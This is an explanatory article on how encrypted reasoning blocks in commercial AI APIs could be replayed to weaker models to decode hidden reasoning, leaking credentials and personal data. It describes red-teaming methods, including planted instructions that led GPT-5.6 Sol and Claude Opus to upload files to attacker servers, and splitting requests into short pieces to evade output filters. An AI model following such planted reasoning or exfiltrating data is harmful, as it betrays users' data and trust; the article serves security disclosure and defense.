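Fable 5 could read the reasoning of weaker Claude models, but they could not read Fable 5's, which protected it from the attack. This restriction was probably deliberate, because Anthropic later listed limits on passing reasoning from advanced models to weaker ones among its existing defenses. Anthropic could presumably have isolated Opus 4.8 in the same way, but a developer who switched from Opus to a cheaper model mid-conversation would then have lost the earlier reasoning.

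OpenAI's older models could not read newer models' blocks, so Luna was the weakest model that could decode reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna is more capable than Haiku 4.5 and complied less readily. One fixed request worked on all the Claude blocks in the researchers' main test, but Luna required varied requests and repeated attempts. OpenAI's limit seems to have made the attack take more work without preventing it.

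Google's weak point was a robotics model that could read blocks from both the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. As long as it could exchange blocks with Google's best chat model, a weakness in the robotics model could expose the chat model's reasoning. Someone assessing the chat model's security might not think to test the robotics model.

### How closely the decoded text matched

A model that seems to be copying hidden text may be making some of it up. The researchers had no original text to compare, so they checked the lengths.

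They gave 17 models 120 problems each from Codeforces, a programming contest site, which makes about 2,000 attempts in all. For each attempt, the API reported how many reasoning tokens the model had used. The researchers decoded the block and sent the resulting text as input to the model that had originally done the reasoning, so that the API would count its tokens. Using the same model matters because different models may divide the same text into tokens differently. They then calculated

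$$r = \frac{\text{tokens in the decoded text}}{\text{reasoning tokens that the API reported}}$$

The median of $r$ was 1.00 for all three providers, and 82% to 89% of the decoded texts were within 5% of the original length. It is therefore very unlikely that the weak models invented the reasoning outright. The amount of reasoning varied widely, up to a limit of 12,000 tokens, and they would have had to guess the right length repeatedly. They weren't summarizing either, because summaries would have been much shorter.

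But two texts of the same length can have different wording. If Haiku had written 1,637 instead of 1,627 in the arithmetic example, the length would probably have stayed the same, but the multiplication would have been wrong. A paraphrase can be as long as the original, and an invented paragraph can offset the length of a missing one. The test also assumes that the providers count tokens accurately for billing. Between 11% and 18% of the texts fell outside the 5% range, so some copies were visibly imperfect.

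Other evidence suggests that the models often copied the wording too. In Green's earlier test, GPT-5.5 reproduced the whole social security number. GPT-5's decoded reasoning came out in broken fragments, which a model inventing a plausible explanation would have had little reason to write. When Panfilov and colleagues decoded blocks from public logs, about nine in ten of the private details they found in real users' sessions also appeared in the visible part of the same session. A weak model that had only the block could hardly have guessed those details.

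In a blog post for the security company Snyk, co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner wrote that the recovered text "can be treated as the original". In the paper, the researchers are more cautious and say they can't guarantee an exact match. The decoded text is probably a good guide to how a model approached a problem, but a conclusion based on a single odd sentence or number needs other evidence. A provider could settle whether the text matches by decrypting some of the same blocks with its key and comparing the results.

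### Harmful text and planted instructions

Panfilov and colleagues adapted a request from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used the same method to recover the details of car theft that Claude Opus 4.8 had left out of its answer. A filter that checked only the answer would have had nothing to block, so only encryption kept the details from users, and the replay flaw defeated it. This was one demonstration involving car thefts that were already notorious, so it doesn't show how much a malicious user could have learned about a more dangerous subject, such as weapons.

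The flaw also threatened the integrity of the model's reasoning, even though nobody could forge or alter a block. An attacker could give a model a malicious instruction and let the model reason about it, and the server would return that reasoning as a valid encrypted block. If the attacker then placed the block in another conversation, the model there might treat the instruction as part of its own earlier reasoning.

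In the researchers' first demonstration, OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned about an instruction to upload copies of PowerPoint files to an outside server. The researchers put the resulting encrypted block in a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. Sol wrote a script that added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server.

The second demonstration used a long run by Claude Opus 4.7 on PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out part of the training of other models. The researchers had Haiku 4.5 reason about an instruction to keep a file of notes on the research method and upload it after every change, then inserted the resulting block near the end of the run. When Opus resumed the work, it kept the notes and uploaded them after each change.

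This attack requires the victim to continue a conversation that the attacker has prepared. This could happen because long agent runs are expensive, so someone who wants to build on a published one may prefer to resume it rather than start again. Green had warned in May of another route, through chat apps that pass users' input to the API so carelessly that a user can insert a block. Attackers could also use replays against a provider's own safeguards, for instance by adding reasoning in which the model has already agreed to a harmful request.

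Someone who read Sol's script carefully could have found the upload, but could not have told from the visible conversation why it was there. A program scanning that conversation for malicious instructions would have missed the one hidden in the encrypted block. When an agent works unattended, the user might not notice the upload at all.

Panfilov and colleagues don't report how often planted instructions succeed. Willison concluded that models are much more likely to follow an instruction if it appears in their own reasoning. This is plausible, because models learn to resist instructions in documents and web pages and have less reason to resist those in their own reasoning. Measuring the difference would require testing the same instruction inside a reasoning block and in plain text.

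### Disclosure and later findings

Green published his results on May 29, 2026. Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July. Before publishing in August, they reported the flaw to the affected providers, to Microsoft and to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

This time, the companies took the report seriously. Every provider acknowledged it, and the researchers write that "subsequently we were unable to launch the same attacks". They add that, as of August, the providers' changes prevented them from reproducing the Codeforces results with their methods.

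That statement covers the attacks the researchers had described. Someone might still find another way to make a model reveal its reasoning, because the model must be able to read that reasoning to continue from it, so the researchers call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden".

It is less clear what the providers changed. Beurer-Kellner wrote that a block now works only in the conversation, and for the model, that produced it. But according to Anthropic's documentation, some models can still read others' blocks. With Claude Fable 5.1, on August 31, Anthropic introduced a check on the preceding conversation, which at first applied by default only to new accounts. Google Cloud tells developers to return blocks only within the same conversation, model and project, and omits mismatched reasoning from the model's input.

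Anthropic has since changed its mind about the risk. It now says that "a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning" by editing the conversation before a block. It also describes such editing as a common technique among people who copy its models without permission. According to Beurer-Kellner, many other researchers reported similar techniques after the August paper appeared. Panfilov and colleagues were probably not the only people who had learned to read the hidden reasoning.

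## Personal data and credentials inside hidden reasoning

The replay flaw exposed users' secrets as well as the providers'. Developers often publish logs of their AI agents' work without removing the encrypted reasoning blocks. In July 2026, anyone with API access could get the providers' own models to write out what those blocks contained. Panfilov and colleagues did this for thousands of public logs and found names, home addresses, passwords and API keys, which are secret codes that let one program use another company's service.

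### How sensitive data gets into the reasoning

A model's reasoning tends to include the facts it is working with. In one session that the researchers decoded, a user had pasted an API key into the chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the key into its reasoning, along with a note that sharing it was a security problem and a plan not to repeat it in the reply. Even if the reply left the key out, the log now contained a second copy.

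A model can see secrets that the user never typed. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that credentials can reach a model through written instructions, program output, and environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs. An agent that runs a crashing program to debug it will read whatever the program prints, including any passwords. Memory is another source. In one decoded block, Claude Opus 4.7 compared a database address in a settings file with the server address it had "per memory".

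Asking a model to remove secrets can also create new copies of them. Panfilov and colleagues found that when users asked an agent to anonymize or clean up a session, the model often reread the conversation and listed in its reasoning the values it had to remove. GPT-5.2 Codex did this with API keys it had to remove from code before publication.

Agents repeat secrets in their visible output too. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's raw agent logs and found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records, from 16 of 45 sessions. The developer wrote only 44 of those records, and the rest were the agents' messages and commands.

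### Tests on models with readable reasoning

Researchers had already measured this habit in open models, whose reasoning anyone can read. *Leaky Thoughts* (Tommaso Green et al., 2025) tested 13 models as personal assistants, using 20 fictional user profiles with 26 details each, such as name, age and health conditions. The researchers asked whether the assistant should share each detail in each of eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, which made 4,160 prompts. The models were told to write a placeholder such as `<age>` in their reasoning instead of the real value.

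The models mostly did not follow the instruction to use placeholders. The eight reasoning models among the 13 tested used at least one real detail in 19% to 78% of their reasoning texts, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 followed the instruction most often, but it used a placeholder in only 5% of its texts. The researchers read 100 of the leaking texts and found that about three-quarters restated a single detail, as when a model asked whether to give out the user's age first wrote down the age.

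When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models included private details in their reasoning about 12 percentage points more often but kept them out of their answers about 10 points more often. A developer who checks only the answers could therefore conclude that a model has become safer with personal data even though its logs contain more of it.

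The researchers also stopped the models just before they answered and replaced every private detail in the reasoning with a placeholder. On average, the answers scored 3 points higher on withholding what they should, but 8 points lower on sharing what they should.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, found the same pattern with other people's data. He gave an assistant for a hospital, tax office or similar service a system prompt containing three fictional records, one of them the logged-in user's, and forbade it to tell the user anything about the other two people. In the four model families that could reason before answering, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. The largest Olmo model he tested rarely leaked data in its answers, but half of its replies exposed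 a protected record in either the reasoning or the answer.

Even a refusal could reveal private information. When the user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. The model had looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before refusing. Encrypting that reasoning would not have prevented this leak, because the refusal itself tells the user that the person is more likely to have a diagnosis.

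It is unclear how much instructions can help. Otroshi Shahreza added a rule against repeating personal data in the reasoning, and it did not significantly reduce these hidden leaks in any model. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* that such prompts do work, especially on the strongest models, while weaker ones need further training. The two results may be compatible, since Otroshi Shahreza tested open models of modest size. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) treats the leaks as a general failure to follow instructions while reasoning. It proposes training models on instructions unrelated to privacy, such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein, and then testing whether they also follow privacy rules.

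A second program could instead filter the reasoning after the model has written it. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared several such filters and found that none was best overall. A Claude Opus model used as a judge caught the most leaks, a smaller specialized model gave the best protection for the riskiest data, and both performed worse on some models' styles of reasoning.

### The scan of public sessions

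These tests used fictional people and models with readable reasoning, but Panfilov and colleagues scanned real logs from closed models. They collected 6,708 agent sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face that still contained encrypted blocks, and had the providers' weaker models decode 315,320 of the blocks. About three-quarters of the decoded blocks came from GPT models and the rest from Claude.

The researchers counted leaks in 1,028 blocks (0.3%) and 328 sessions (4.9%). The session rate is higher because a session averages 47 blocks and counts if any of them contains a leak. The session rate also matters more to someone deciding whether to publish a log, since people usually publish whole sessions. Both figures appear to include benchmark runs, in which agents work on standard test tasks, often with invented personal details.

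The paper gives three totals for the leaked items. Each counts distinct values, so a password that appears ten times counts once.

| Total | Items counted | Benchmark runs |
|---|---|---|
| 549 | 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials | Included |
| 912 | The same 549, plus 363 technical identifiers such as file paths and web addresses | Included |
| 704 | Every category, including "other" | Excluded |

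The total of 704 is the closest estimate of what real users exposed, but 279 of those items are file or repository paths, which are usually much less sensitive than passwords. Real users' sessions also contained 204 items of personal information, including 130 names and 36 postal addresses. Another 126 items were credentials, made up of 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. All nine payment card numbers in the larger totals came from benchmark runs.

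### How models labelled the leaks

Panfilov and colleagues used language models to label the 315,320 blocks, which were too many to read by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 first listed anything in each block that might be sensitive. It flagged 27,165 blocks, but many of the flagged items were harmless, such as the name of a setting without its value or a dummy key made of x's. A second labeller then judged whether the flagged values looked like real secrets or personal data.

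The second labeller was told to judge only whether a value looked like a credential, and to ignore any claim that a key had been revoked or was just for testing. The researchers describe the credentials in one example as live, but they report no test of whether the 62 API keys worked. Some evidence suggests that many may not have. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for connecting agents to tools, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. At that rate, five or six of the 62 keys would have worked, although keys that people use in actual sessions may be valid more often.

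The second labeller accepted 373 file paths, more than any other type of item except names, even though its instructions said to reject them. This is probably because it sometimes labelled several values together and was instructed to accept the whole group if one was genuine, so a harmless path could have been counted because it was grouped with a real password. Dummy keys could have been counted in the same way, which would make the credential figures somewhat too high as well.

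However, the researchers report second judgments for only 6,950 of the flagged blocks, about a quarter. If the rest contained genuine items at the same rate, about 4,000 blocks would be leaking instead of 1,028. But the judged blocks may not have been chosen at random, so this is only a rough indication of how much the scan could have missed.

Of the 704 items from real users, 64 appeared only in the reasoning, including 11 of the API keys. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that these came from the model's memory, or that the user had removed them from the visible text before publishing. Copying errors might also account for some of them. If the decoding model got one character of a long key wrong, the key would no longer match the visible one and could be counted as new. The researchers deleted the recovered secrets after classifying and counting them, which protected the users but means nobody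 can recheck the labels.

The scan shows that closed models copy real people's secrets into their hidden reasoning. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in general, because people who publish logs are not typical users. The researchers expect the problem to be worse in private logs, since agents inside companies handle more sensitive material. That seems likely, but they did not measure it.

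### Sharing a transcript safely

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why the payment page of her online shop has stopped working.

1. The agent opens the shop's settings file, which contains an API key for the payment service. The model reasons about whether this is the right key and copies it out as it does so. The log now contains the key twice, once in the readable file contents and once inside an encrypted block.
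2. The developer wants to publish the session as an example for others. She searches the log for the key, finds it in the file contents and replaces it with "REMOVED". A second search finds nothing, because the key's characters don't appear in the encrypted text.
3. A stranger downloads the log and, before the providers' fixes, replays the block to a weaker model. The model writes out the reasoning, including the key.

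Software that scans files for secrets would have failed for the same reason as the developer's search. She also couldn't have cut the key out of the block, because she couldn't tell where it was and the provider would have rejected an altered block. If she had asked the agent to clean up the log, it might have produced a new block listing every secret in the log.

A developer can delete the blocks before sharing a session. In the Snyk post, Panfilov and colleagues call this the only remedy at that stage, and in their paper they recommend it whenever the agent has had access to anything private. Developers often can't be sure whether it has, so it makes sense to delete the blocks every time unless someone needs to resume the session. Most readers lose nothing, because they couldn't read the blocks anyway.

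If she has already published the log, she should have the payment service cancel the key and issue a new one. Deleting the blocks isn't enough, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of a file and other people may have downloaded it. In *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, a report for the Japanese technology site ASCII, Raymond (2026) advised developers who had published such logs to check them for keys and passwords and change these where necessary. They can't check inside the blocks, so they have to go by what the agent could have read. If it opened a settings file, they should replace every key in that file.

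The providers' fixes in August made this less urgent but did not undo earlier copying. In its post, Snyk advises users to treat sensitive information in exposed reasoning as breached. Old secrets can still be useful, since research cited in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) shows that many credentials in public code remained valid long after their owners published them.

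Keeping the key away from the model is safer still. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* proposes a vault, a separate program that holds the key and makes the authenticated request for the agent. The model can ask for a payment record without reading the key, so it has no key to copy into its reasoning. But a vault is little help with personal data that the agent needs to read, such as the name and passport number for a flight booking. Nobody can cancel a leaked date of birth or home address as they can a key, so removing the blocks before publishing matters even more for personal data.

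### What providers owe the people in the text

Hidden reasoning can include personal data about people who have never used the AI system that produced it. Panfilov and colleagues decoded a block of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning that lists what appear to be a hair salon's clients by name, with their treatments and the prices they paid. The clients had no reason to expect their names to be in an encrypted block in a public log, and no practical way to find out.

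The researchers want providers to disclose that hidden reasoning contains personal information and to explain how they protect it. A provider has the readable reasoning before encrypting it, so it could scan the text and attach a notice when a block contains, for example, a postal address or an API key. The notice would warn developers to remove the block before sharing a log. Filters miss things, so a block without a notice may still contain sensitive data.

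Data protection law may require more of providers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to obtain a copy of the personal data an organization processes about them and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. Encryption doesn't make personal data anonymous while someone holds the key. The regulation, which dates from 2016, doesn't mention model reasoning, so anyone applying it here has to work from its general rules.

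Stateless APIs make these rights hard to use. If a client asks the salon for her data, the salon may hold the encrypted block but can't read it. The AI provider can read the block, but no longer has it if it stores nothing after each request. A provider could solve this by letting a customer send back a block from its own account and receive a list of the personal details in it. The provider would have to verify the account carefully, or the service would become another way to read stolen blocks.

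Providers might object that their models' reasoning is a trade secret. The regulation allows for trade secrets, but its preamble adds that they should not lead an organization to refuse a person all information. The objection is weak for a list of names, addresses and treatments, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from it about how the model reasons. It is stronger when the model has drawn its own conclusions about someone, for instance that a client is probably ill, because explaining such a guess could mean disclosing the reasoning behind it. But a wrong guess might harm the client more than a correct address would, so she would have more reason to see it.

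Erasure is simpler in one respect, because the salon can delete a block without reading it. If the provider stores the conversation, it would have to delete the hidden reasoning along with the visible messages. Neither the salon nor the provider can erase copies that strangers have already downloaded.

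## Repairs to the encrypted design and their limits

The providers originally checked that an encrypted reasoning block was genuine, but not that it belonged where the client had put it. Panfilov and colleagues propose several repairs, which differ mainly in whom they stop. It is fairly easy to shut out a stranger who has found someone else's block, but much harder to stop a customer who wants to read the reasoning behind his own questions, because the model has to keep reading that reasoning for him.

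### Binding to an account, a conversation or a model

The simplest repair is to include the customer's account identifier in the associated data when the provider encrypts the reasoning. Suppose Ben finds Alice's agent log online and sends one of its blocks from his own account. The server checks the block using Ben's identifier, finds that the tag doesn't match, and rejects the block. Ben also can't plant a block of his own in a session that Alice will resume, because it would fail the check under her account. The provider needs no extra records, since it already knows which account is making the request.

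Account binding breaks some legitimate uses. The reasoning is lost when someone else continues a published agent run, or when colleagues hand over a session between accounts that the provider hasn't linked. Account binding also can't separate users who share an account. For example, all the users of a travel app reach the model through the developer's account, so one user could still replay another's blocks if the app let users insert them. It also doesn't stop customers from decoding their own blocks, which a company copying a model would want to do.

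A provider can also bind a block to its conversation, so that it fails in any other, even under the same account. But if the provider keeps no record of conversations, the client has to send the session identifier with each request, and a customer could put an old identifier on a new conversation. The provider can instead bind the block to a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the conversation itself. Any change to the earlier text then invalidates the reasoning that follows, even when a program edits old messages for a good reason.

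Binding encrypted reasoning to the model that produced it would have stopped Claude Haiku from copying out Opus's reasoning, but it would also disrupt developers who change models mid-task. A one-way rule like the one that protected Claude Fable 5 is less disruptive, though it still affects developers who switch to a weaker model to save money.

### Chaining the blocks

Developers *fork* long conversations (continue in two directions from the same point), *compact* them (replace old turns with a summary to save space) and switch them to cheaper models. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to preserve these practices but expected that binding each block to the complete earlier transcript would break them, so they proposed binding it only to the account, the session and the block immediately before it.

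Their paper uses one symbol for both the reasoning and the hash. If $r_n$ is the reasoning text in block $n$ and $a_{n+1}$ is the associated data of the next block, the formula is

$$a_{n+1} = H(\text{user} \,\|\, \text{session} \,\|\, H(r_n \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1)$$

The hash function $H$ turns a text of any length into a short value. Changing one character of the text changes the value, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the value to the text. The sign $\|$ joins items together. The salts are extra values mixed into the hashes. The paper doesn't say whether the provider keeps the salts secret, but the provider should, because otherwise someone who saw the associated data could guess a short piece of reasoning and check each guess by hashing it.

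Suppose Alice asks a coding assistant to find out why her payment page fails, then to fix it, then to write a test for it. The model's reasoning in the three turns is $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The first block has no predecessor, so let $r_0$ be an empty text. The associated data are then

$$a_1 = H(\text{Alice} \,\|\, s \,\|\, H(r_0 \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1)$$
$$a_2 = H(\text{Alice} \,\|\, s \,\|\, H(r_1 \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1)$$
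$$a_3 = H(\text{Alice} \,\|\, s \,\|\, H(r_2 \,\|\, \text{salt}_2) \,\|\, \text{salt}_1)$$

When Alice sends a fourth message, her client returns all three blocks. The server computes $a_1$ and uses it to check and decrypt the first block. This gives it $r_1$, which it uses to compute $a_2$ and check the second block, and so on. If Alice's client swapped the second and third blocks, the server would check the third block against $r_1$ instead of $r_2$, and the check would fail. If Ben sent Alice's blocks, the check would fail at the first block because his identifier differs from hers.

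Suppose Alice forks the conversation after the second turn, asking for a test in one branch and for tidier code in the other. Both new blocks follow $r_2$, so they have the same associated data $a_3$ and both branches pass. The branches must share a session identifier, because a new one would invalidate the first two blocks. Alice could also swap the new blocks between the branches without causing an error, but this matters little because both blocks are hers.

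Compaction is more difficult. If Alice's client replaces the first two turns with a summary and keeps the third block, the server no longer has $r_2$ and can't compute $a_3$, so an honest customer's block would fail the check. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a *Merkle tree*, in which the provider hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. With the root and a few of the intermediate hashes, the provider can confirm that a surviving block belonged to the conversation without seeing the deleted ones. It would normally check only the order of the surviving blocks, not whether any are missing. The provider has to keep a root for every conversation that someone might resume, so the design is no longer fully stateless, but a root is typically only 32 bytes, far smaller than the reasoning itself.

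The formula doesn't include the model's name, so if Alice switches to a cheaper model after the third turn, all three blocks pass and the new model continues from the old one's reasoning. This is convenient for Alice, but the attack also depended on it.

Panfilov and colleagues concede that an attacker could still replay an entire conversation in order, but argue that this would require far more resources than replaying a single captured block. That is true of a block from the middle of a long agent run. But if a customer asks one programming question and gets one block back, as in the researchers' Codeforces tests, that block is the entire chain. The customer already has everything needed to replay it, so chaining would hardly slow him down. To stop him, the provider would have to restrict which models can read the block, which the proposed chain does not do.

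The formula also leaves out the visible messages, although the paper describes the chain as covering users' turns. As written, the formula would let a customer rewrite the messages around his own blocks.

### Keeping records on the server

The paper also lists a rule that the server should never accept the same block twice. This conflicts with how stateless APIs work. Alice's client returns her first block with her second message and again with her third, when the server would have to reject it. Forks would also fail, as would a request that the client resends after losing its connection. The rule could work if the client returned only the newest block, but then the provider would have to store the earlier reasoning. Any version of the rule requires the server to keep a list of the blocks it has accepted.

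A provider that keeps records could instead store the reasoning on its own servers and give the client a random identifier for it. A published log would then contain no encrypted reasoning, and the provider could delete the original at any time. However, this approach adds storage costs, conflicts with zero data retention, and makes the API more complicated.

Panfilov and colleagues write that server storage "fundamentally precludes" replay and extraction. That claim seems too strong. Anyone can copy an identifier as easily as an encrypted block, so the server still has to check who sent it and in which conversation. Even then, the conversation's owner could ask the model to repeat the stored reasoning.

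### Dealing with old blocks

New bindings can't protect blocks that providers have already issued, because the old blocks don't contain the account or session. According to Panfilov and colleagues, providers can fix this only by retiring the old keys and refusing every block encrypted with them. This would make published blocks permanently unreadable, but it would also cut off legitimate old sessions, such as a company's paused workflow.

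The researchers therefore suggest a transition period in which the server accepts both old and new blocks. During this period, customers could submit old transcripts for re-encryption once the provider confirmed that they owned the original sessions. But strangers could still try to decode published blocks until the period ended. Ownership may also be hard to prove, since an old block doesn't show who created it. If the provider stored nothing for a customer, it has little to check the claim against, so the customers who depend most on their own transcripts might be the hardest to help.

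Revocation is more selective, because a provider that sees someone misusing a block can add that block to a list and refuse it from then on, without most customers noticing. But the provider has to find the block first, and by then someone may have decoded it. Revoking the key instead would be practical only if each key covered few customers, since revoking a single global key would interrupt everyone.

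### Detection and refusal

A provider can look for signs of extraction, such as the same block appearing in many unrelated sessions or one account causing many decryption errors, but it has to allow for developers who often fork conversations. Attackers can also spread their requests across accounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an attempt to extract reasoning in July 2026 that involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. An average of about four requests per user would attract little attention, so the provider has to compare activity across accounts. OpenAI said the campaign began on July 1 and that it had fully disrupted it by July 28.

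Providers can also train models to refuse to copy out their reasoning, whether or not the block is valid. This helps where binding can't, such as when a customer asks the original model for the reasoning from his own conversation. But a model that refuses once may comply when someone rephrases the request, and the provider has to train every model that can read the blocks. If the training is too broad, a model might also refuse to tell ordinary users how it reached an answer. Panfilov and colleagues describe this training as future work.

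Filters on a model's output are a second barrier. The researchers got around some of OpenAI's safeguards by asking GPT-5.6 Luna for the reasoning in pieces of fewer than 50 tokens. A filter that looks for long copied passages could miss pieces this short, and might also miss a translation or a close paraphrase.

### The limit of encryption

Encryption can hide reasoning from people who have only the encrypted block, but it can't guarantee secrecy from someone who can prompt a model that receives the decrypted text. A model must be able to read earlier reasoning to continue from it. Binding can limit this exposure, at best to the original customer prompting the model that wrote the reasoning. Secrecy then depends on that model's refusals and the provider's filters. Even if both worked perfectly, better encryption would not prevent leaks through the length and timing of the reasoning, as Green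 pointed out on Cryptography Engineering.

Deleting the reasoning after each turn would prevent later prompts from extracting it, though the model could still reveal it during the turn. Deletion may do little harm in simple chats. AWS's *Thinking encryption* states that developers who use Claude through Amazon strictly need to return the reasoning blocks only when the model uses tools.

Deleting reasoning may hurt performance much more in long tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports what happened when GPT-5.6 Sol retained its reasoning and used compaction. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games. In one game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings. OpenAI was testing its own product, and it changed both settings together, so the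 result doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning. Still, it suggests that a provider would be reluctant to delete reasoning from agents that work for hours.

### What the providers have deployed

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its August 31 check on Claude Fable 5.1 covers the system prompt, the tools and every message before a block. Each block also records the one before it. This is close to the full-transcript binding that Panfilov and colleagues expected to break normal use. Anthropic has made it workable partly by allowing exceptions.

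Forked conversations should pass, because both branches begin with the same unedited history. For compaction, Anthropic recommends replacing the whole history with a summary and returning no old blocks. Developers can also let Anthropic's server write the summary, which doesn't count as an edit. If the conversation moves to a model that can't read the earlier blocks, the API drops them and continues.

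Some ordinary programming habits now cause errors. Putting the current time in the system prompt changes the prompt with every request, which invalidates all the earlier reasoning. Deleting an old reminder invalidates the reasoning after it, as does a link to the "latest screenshot" that returns a new image. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks dropped instead of getting an error, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens, which customers pay for.

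The protection applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies by default only to accounts created since August 31. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. This leaves a copier with an older account free to edit conversations on those four models. In early September, Anthropic said later models would enforce the check for all users, but this hasn't happened for the three 5.5 models. The separate account check covers Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

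Even where both checks apply, a customer can add a message to his own conversation asking for the reasoning. Anthropic then has to rely on refusals and on classifiers, programs that try to recognize such requests. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports the company's claim that its new defenses reduced suspected extraction by up to 99%. That figure is the best case, and suspected extraction would also fall if attackers switched to a method that Anthropic doesn't recognize.

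OpenAI described its repairs in a post on September 30. According to Tom's Hardware, the company closed the route that let people replay other users' blocks and strengthened protections between users, workspaces, organizations and model families. It also checks replies as the model writes them and holds back text that might expose reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that it still had to extend these protections to partner-hosted versions of its models, and that attacks through tool outputs required further checks.

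Those repairs left at least one route open. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that the security firm Xint found it in August. OpenAI's compaction feature has a model compress a long conversation into an encrypted item. Xint had GPT-5.6 Sol produce reasoning and compact the conversation. Because the same model did both, OpenAI's new limits on moving reasoning between models didn't apply. Xint then gave the encrypted item to the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models and asked them to repeat their input word for word, which revealed Sol's reasoning.

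OpenAI fixed this flaw on October 23 and paid Xint $6,000. OpenAI had restricted the original block but not the new item that contained the same reasoning. An effective restriction has to cover anything the provider makes from the hidden text, including summaries and compacted conversations.

Google has described little beyond its rule that cloud developers keep a block to its original conversation, model and project.

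| Repair | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account binding | On four recent models | Protections between users and organizations | By cloud project |
| Conversation binding | All accounts on two models; new accounts on four others | Not described in detail | Same conversation required |
| Limits between models | Yes, especially from stronger to weaker | Yes | Same model required |
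| Checks for extraction | Classifiers | Holds back suspicious output | Not described |
| Retirement of old keys | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced; blocks "never expire" |

### Whether old public blocks are still readable

Assodigitale's August article *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA* reports that the companies corrected the flaw and that the researchers' procedure could no longer recover private information. But it also reports Panfilov's view that some reasoning could still be extracted and that eliminating the risk would require redesigning the APIs. In the article, Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman says the company was developing short-term measures. Google and OpenAI did not comment.

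Aciman's statement is compatible with the researchers' report that their attacks had stopped working, since Anthropic could have blocked the known method quickly while preparing the broader check it introduced on August 31. He added that the research had not involved recovering encryption keys, accessing Anthropic's infrastructure or taking personal data from its systems. The last claim is accurate if it refers to stored data, but the researchers did obtain personal data from public logs by having Anthropic's servers decrypt the blocks in them.

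The accounts of what remained readable also don't conflict, because Panfilov and colleagues were referring only to their own attacks. Xint's discovery supports Panfilov's warning by showing that customers could still extract newly generated OpenAI reasoning until October. It doesn't show that a stranger could decode someone else's old block.

Anthropic's newer checks don't explain why old Claude blocks are protected. Its account binding covers only recent models, and limits between models wouldn't stop Haiku 4.5 from reading its own earlier reasoning. Anthropic hasn't said whether it now rejects the old blocks altogether or relies on refusals and filters that a new request could get around. The published method no longer works, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the old blocks are permanently unreadable. Until the providers confirm that they have retired the old keys, people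 who published logs should assume that someone may still find a way to decode the blocks in them.

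## Copying a model from its answers and its reasoning

A company that can't obtain a closed model's weights can still pay to ask the model questions and train its own model on the replies. This is called distillation, with the closed model as the *teacher* and the company's model as the *student*. Hiding the teacher's reasoning makes distillation harder, but a company that can't read the reasoning can often produce a usable substitute for it.

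### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

Suppose a company wants a small model to get better at mathematics. It collects a few thousand questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It then shows the student each question $x$ and trains it to predict the teacher's reply $y$ one token at a time. The training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

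where $p_S$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

If the question is 17 × 24 and the reply is just "408", the student can reduce the loss by memorizing the number. If the reply also explains that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that these add up to 408, the student is trained on several small steps that also work for other numbers. According to Panfilov and colleagues, an answer exposes only the endpoint of the teacher's computation, while reasoning lets the student imitate how the teacher broke the problem down. Real answers often include a short worked solution, which makes the difference smaller than in this example, but they leave out most of the search that led to it.

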